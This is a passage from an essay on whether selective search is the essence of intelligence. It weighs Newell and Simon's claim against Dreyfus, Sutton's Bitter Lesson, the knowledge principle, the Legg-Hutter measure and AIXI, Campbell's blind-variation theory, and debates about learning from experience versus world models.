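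The experiment does not explain how people come up with the right description. Ohlsson points out that Gestalt theory does not either, because it never specified how a poor view of a problem turns into a better one.

### When everything counts as search

Almost any process can be described as a search. A ball rolling into a valley can be described as searching for the lowest point, and a calculator adding two numbers as searching a space with one candidate at each step. Newell and Simon themselves counted solving a simple equation as search, although it involves no wrong turns. If the word covers all of these cases, search is necessary for intelligence, but only because any process would qualify.

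Rival theories are easy to absorb in the same way. Newell and Simon complained that behaviourism and Gestalt theory were so vague that one could reinterpret them as information processing. Their criticism also illustrates how easily their own framework can absorb other theories. *The SP Theory of Intelligence* (Wolff, 2015) presents intelligence as the compression of information, and then describes compression as a search for matching patterns. Wolff and a supporter of search could each count the other's theory as a version of their own.

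The claim has content only if "search" is defined more strictly. One reasonable requirement is that the system produces alternatives that could fail, tests them, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Researchers can check for this by interfering with the testing step, which should make the system's choices worse, and by giving it problems with more plausible alternatives, which should usually take it longer. Experiments of this kind on Leela's chess network found some evidence that the network represents alternatives even when it plays without a separate search.

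In this stricter sense, plenty of intelligent behaviour involves no search. A fluent reader does not try out several meanings for each familiar word, and a trained network can label a photograph in one pass. Neither ability is general, however. The claim that general intelligence requires search would fail if a system could solve a wide range of unfamiliar problems without ever weighing alternatives or acting to see what happens. The strongest systems of 2026 instead reason at length, run tests, make repeated attempts, or explore.

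### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from the history of AI that general methods which use large amounts of computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Researchers like to build in what they know, which helps at first, but progress then levels off while computation keeps getting cheaper. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving no matter how much computation is added.

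The essay gives four cases. In chess, a program based on deep search defeated the world champion in 1997, after other researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Search and learning from self-play brought similar success in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, starting with a competition in the 1970s. In computer vision, learning networks replaced programs designed to detect edges and simple shapes.

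People sometimes cite the essay as an argument for search in particular, but only the two games clearly support that reading. Vision networks succeeded through learning, and Sutton notes that they kept some built-in knowledge, such as the assumption that a cat looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. The essay is mainly advice on how to do research. A field where hand-built knowledge kept its lead while computation grew a thousandfold would be evidence against that advice, but not necessarily against any of the four claims about intelligence.

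Sutton has since described large language models as both a positive and a negative example. In an interview published as Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said that they improved enormously by using more computation, but that their reliance on human writing will eventually hold them back. He also said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", but have been enemies in practice because researchers who loved existing knowledge wanted it to win. The search for elliptic curves of high rank is an example of using both, since it combined an enormous number of trials with a technique that Elkies had devised 20 years earlier.

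### Seeing what is relevant

Newell and Simon wrote that intelligence, for a system with limited resources, "consists in making wise choices of what to do next". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this left out the most important part. In the 1960s he examined a record of a chess player thinking aloud. The player noticed that an opposing rook was undefended, and only then began to work through moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". Chess programs counted out, but in his view nothing in the theory of heuristic search explained how the player had zeroed in.

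A programmer could add a rule to look for undefended pieces. Dreyfus replied that the list of such rules would never end, because almost anything can matter in the right circumstances. Someone betting on a horse normally considers its age, past races and jockey. But the horse may be allergic to a plant that grows by the track, or the jockey may have quarrelled with the owner that morning. A program that checked every such fact would never place a bet. If it used rules to decide which facts to check, it would need further rules for applying those rules.

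Simon replied that experts recognise patterns stored in memory, as chess masters do. Neural networks have since made this reply much stronger. AlphaZero's network performs a mechanical form of zeroing in by giving each legal move a probability, and nobody wrote rules specifying which features of a position matter. This confirms part of Dreyfus's criticism, because explicit rules did turn out to be a poor way to decide what is relevant. It also shows that a computer can make such judgments, which he had doubted.

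A chess network can play at a high level without search, but adding search raised the ratings of AlphaZero and Leela by more than 400 points. François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, also wants to combine neural networks with search. In 2025 he and Mike Knoop founded the company Ndea to build systems that search through possible programs, with neural networks suggesting which ones to try.

The idea that intelligence consists in choosing well what to try has a second gap, because a solver also has to recognise success. In the experiments with repeated attempts, one language model produced a correct answer among its attempts at almost every problem in a mathematics set, but even the best method of picking an answer chose a wrong one more than half the time. Newell and Simon's phrase can be read broadly enough to cover this, since accepting an answer is also a choice of what to do next.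 But read that way, the claim means little more than that intelligent systems make good decisions.

### The knowledge principle

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1991), Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued for what they called the knowledge principle: a system performs at a high level mainly because of what it knows about its subject, rather than how it searches. A doctor who recognises measles does not search through all known diseases, and a doctor who had never heard of measles could not make up for it with a better search procedure.

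Feigenbaum had good evidence from DENDRAL, a program he had helped develop at Stanford from 1965. It worked out the structure of a molecule from measurements of its fragments, and Newell and Simon counted it among the very few programs of the time that performed at an expert level. Its strength came from chemical knowledge, which ruled out most structures before the program considered them in detail. But DENDRAL still generated possible structures and tested them against the measurements. It shows that knowledge can make a search far smaller, which Simon had always accepted.

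The dispute is therefore partly about how much to rely on knowledge and how much on search, and Lenat and Feigenbaum agreed that there is a continuum between already knowing an answer and being able to search for it. A stronger disagreement concerns where the knowledge should come from. In 1984 Lenat began a project called Cyc, whose staff spent decades writing down common-sense facts and rules by hand. Language models learned a much wider range of such knowledge from text. Their success supports both the knowledge principle's emphasis on broad knowledge and Sutton's view that people should not try to write it all in themselves.

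Newell and Simon's claim would be weaker if knowledge kept reducing the need for search, even on unfamiliar problems, until almost no search was needed. The planning experiments suggest the opposite, at least for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasoned at much greater length when random letters replaced the familiar names.

### Definitions by outcome and by process

In *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Marek Rosa and Jan Feyereisl of the company GoodAI treat intelligence as a tool for searching for solutions. They define it as the ability to acquire skills that narrow the search and steer it towards promising areas. For example, a newborn baby has almost no chance of finding its own way to an airport, because it would have to search through so many possible movements. A child who has learned to walk and open doors has far fewer possibilities to consider.

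Other definitions name an outcome and leave open how a system achieves it. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They measured it as

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simpler environments count for more.

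Suppose there were only three environments, whose shortest programs are 2, 3 and 5 bits long. Their weights are 0.25, 0.125 and about 0.031. An agent that earns rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 in them scores 0.25. A second agent that earns 0.4, 0.8 and 1 scores about 0.23, even though it does better in two of the three. The real sum has infinitely many terms, and no program can calculate the length of the shortest program in every case, so researchers can only approximate the measure.

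The formula does not refer to search. An agent that looked up its actions in a huge table would score the same as one that worked out the same actions. The philosopher Ned Block used a similar case in 1981 to argue that outcomes are not enough for intelligence. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation of up to an hour. It would talk like an intelligent person, but most people would say that the intelligence belonged to whoever had written the replies.

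An outcome definition allows fair comparisons between systems that work differently, but Block's machine would score highly under it. A process definition excludes that machine, but could also exclude an intelligent system that works in an unexpected way. Defining intelligence as selective search also makes it true by definition that selective search is the essence of intelligence, so anyone who uses that definition can't present the claim as a discovery.

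### Why an ideal agent needs no heuristics

Hutter also described the agent that would get the highest possible score on the formula, which he called AIXI. Before each action it does the following:

1. It considers every program that could have produced everything it has observed so far, and gives shorter programs more weight.
2. For every possible course of action up to some future time, it uses these programs to predict the rewards.
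3. It takes the first action of the best course, observes what happens, and starts again.

AIXI doesn't need heuristics to decide which possibilities to leave out, because it considers them all. A chess program estimates how good a position is because it cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game. With unlimited computation, it could follow them all and wouldn't need the estimate. Newell and Simon tied heuristic search to limited resources from the start, setting aside imaginary systems that could explore every branch of a growing tree at once.

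AIXI is therefore a counterexample to the claim that selective search is the essence of all possible intelligence, but not to the narrower claim about systems that could exist. Even AIXItl, Hutter's version with limits on the length and running time of programs, has to consider about 2³⁰⁰ programs if the length limit is 300 bits, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) calls such agents physically infeasible and argues that systems with realistic resources depend on several kinds of learning that help one another out of dead ends.

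Unlimited computation also does not remove the need for trials in the world. AIXI can work out the consequences of what it knows without guessing, but it would be no better than the robot at telling which of the two identical doors leads to the shaft.

AIXI also has to start by treating some possible worlds as more likely than others, and which ones it favours depends on the programming language used to measure the programs. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI repeat one fixed pattern of behaviour indefinitely, because it expects disaster if it tries anything else. Although it reasons perfectly from its starting assumptions, it never makes the trial that would correct them.

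### Campbell's blind variation

In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that every real increase in knowledge depends on blind variation and selective retention. One process generates variations with no means of predicting which will succeed, and another keeps the ones that do. Campbell applied this to evolution, perception, creative thought and science.

He argues that going beyond existing knowledge means exploring the unknown. An explorer cannot use existing knowledge to predict which steps will succeed, because if that were possible, the result would not be new. He concludes that the explorer has to try some steps to find out which ones succeed.

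"Blind" does not mean random. Someone who works through a lock's combinations in order from 0000 is following a strict system, but is blind to which combination will work. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, acknowledges having confused the two in earlier work, and proposes a measure of how creative an idea is:

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is how likely the idea was to come to mind at first, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the person already knew about its usefulness. Each runs from 0 to 1. An idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 scores about 0.41. A mathematician who applies the quadratic formula knows it will work, so v is 1 and the score is 0.

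The measure makes blindness a matter of degree, which answers critics who object that creative people are guided by what they know. When James Watson was working out how the four bases of DNA pair up, he knew that one of four arrangements had to be right, so Simonton puts v at about 0.25 for each. But the measure also makes the theory true by definition, since no idea can count as creative unless its inventor was partly blind to its value. Simonton concedes that the theory can look like a tautology.

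Simonton defends Campbell's theory by deriving predictions from it, including that people who produce more work have more successes, but not a higher share of successes. If creators learned to foresee which works would succeed, those with more practice should have a higher share. Several studies have challenged the prediction. Simonton now thinks it was a mistake to apply the theory to finished works, which have already passed through much selection, instead of to individual ideas. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can count the ideas that a person considers and drops.

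### Learning that does not select

Campbell's claim is easier to test against a rival explanation. Cziko (1995), in *Universal Selection Theory*, contrasts selection with instruction, in which the environment shapes something directly. For example, a locksmith can push a blank key into a lock, look at the marks the lock leaves on it, and file the key to fit, without making a batch of keys and throwing away the ones that fail.

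Biologists have been able to tell instruction from selection. Some used to think that bacteria acquired resistance in response to an attack. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate cultures of bacteria and exposed each to a virus. If the virus caused resistance, the cultures should have had similar numbers of survivors, but if resistance had arisen by chance beforehand, the few cultures in which it arose early should have had a great many. The numbers varied enormously, which favoured selection. In *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*, another chapter of his book, Cziko observes that theories of instruction have repeatedly given way to theories of selection in this manner.

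Neural network training is a harder case for Campbell. Suppose a network has one adjustable number, w, and its error is (w − 3)². If w is 5, the slope of the error is 2 × (5 − 3) = 4. The slope is positive, so the program lowers w without trying 4.9 and 5.1 to see which is better. Backpropagation computes such slopes for billions of numbers at once. Each example therefore determines how the network changes, which is instruction rather than selection.

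Cziko accepts that backpropagation does not work by selection, and concludes that Campbell goes too far if he means that every process that produces a good fit must be selective. But he argues that a network may get stuck at a local optimum, and that someone then has to restart it from different random weights, which is blind variation. He adds that people invented backpropagation itself through trial and error.

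The first reply is weaker now because developers usually train a large network from a single random start. The second changes the claim from how a network learns to where its designers' method came from. A better reply is that a network trained on known facts only passes on knowledge that others have already tested. DeepMind's AlphaFold is a test case for this reply. It learned from proteins whose shapes scientists had measured, then predicted the shapes of others, and later measurements confirmed many of its predictions. Those who side with Campbell can say that a prediction becomes knowledge only when a measurement confirms it, but if measurements confirm most of the predictions, the variation that produced them was far from blind.

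### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) apply an argument like Campbell's to AI. They write that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie beyond what people understand, so no collection of human data can contain them. An AI that only imitates people may also inherit their mistakes. A system trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world in terms of spirits, and only experiments could have corrected it.

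Their remedy is for AI to learn mainly from its own actions, through reinforcement learning, with rewards that measure real consequences. For example, having someone eat a cake tests it better than having an expert judge its recipe. The expert may reject a good cake because the recipe looks strange, and an AI that learns from such judgments is limited by the expert's taste in recipes.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that won a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. The example shows how much a system can add to human knowledge, but not that it could have succeeded without it. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that earlier programs that learned only from experience, such as AlphaZero, never got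 beyond games and simulations with clear rewards. The successes of 2026 also combined trial and error with human knowledge. OpenAI's agents explored many approaches to the Navier–Stokes problem, but their proof relied on a strategy that human mathematicians had developed.

Silver is now attempting a cleaner test at Ineffable Intelligence, the company he left Google DeepMind to found. Fortune (2026) described him as one of reinforcement learning's most dogmatic supporters. His investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company is building a "superlearner" that will discover all its knowledge through its own experience, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pre-training. If it works, it will be the best evidence yet that trial and error is sufficient. If it fails while systems that start from human data continue to make discoveries,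 that will suggest that trial and error needs a large stock of inherited knowledge.

### World models and the cost of trials

The AI researcher Yann LeCun objects that trial and error is far too slow to be the main source of intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, whereas reinforcement learning systems need vastly more. He thinks the teenager learns faster because they already have a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next. Someone who knows how heavy objects move can predict, without trying it, that a car driven off a cliff will fall.

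This is an objection to making so many trials in the real world, not to search in general, since LeCun's proposed system uses its world model to search for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. Silver and Sutton also recommend world models. The remaining disagreement is about where the model should come from.

Both sides use infants to support their view. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) describes a talk in which Sutton showed a video of an infant crawling and examining toys, as an example of learning from experience. LeCun emphasises that infants learn much of what they know about objects by watching, in the months before they can do much themselves. He therefore expects AI to get most of its world model from observation, for example from video.

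Sutton doubts this because of what he and his colleague Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is much more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains many other agents. An agent's model of the world is therefore a rough approximation, and the agent has to keep correcting it for whichever part of the world it is in. Sutton considers it "a big mistake" to rely on artificial training data, because a program that generates such data can only produce a small and partly wrong world. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Engineers could build a simulator for it only after working out how such flight works, while a drone that learned from its own flights could correct its model whenever a prediction failed.

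Observation is also limited, because it may not show whether one event causes another. Someone who has only watched a barometer knows that the needle falls before a storm, but may not know whether pushing the needle down would cause one. Pushing it would settle the question immediately. A learner could instead watch somebody else push it, as Dreamer 4 learned about Minecraft from recordings of human players, but the learner would then be relying on the other person's trial.
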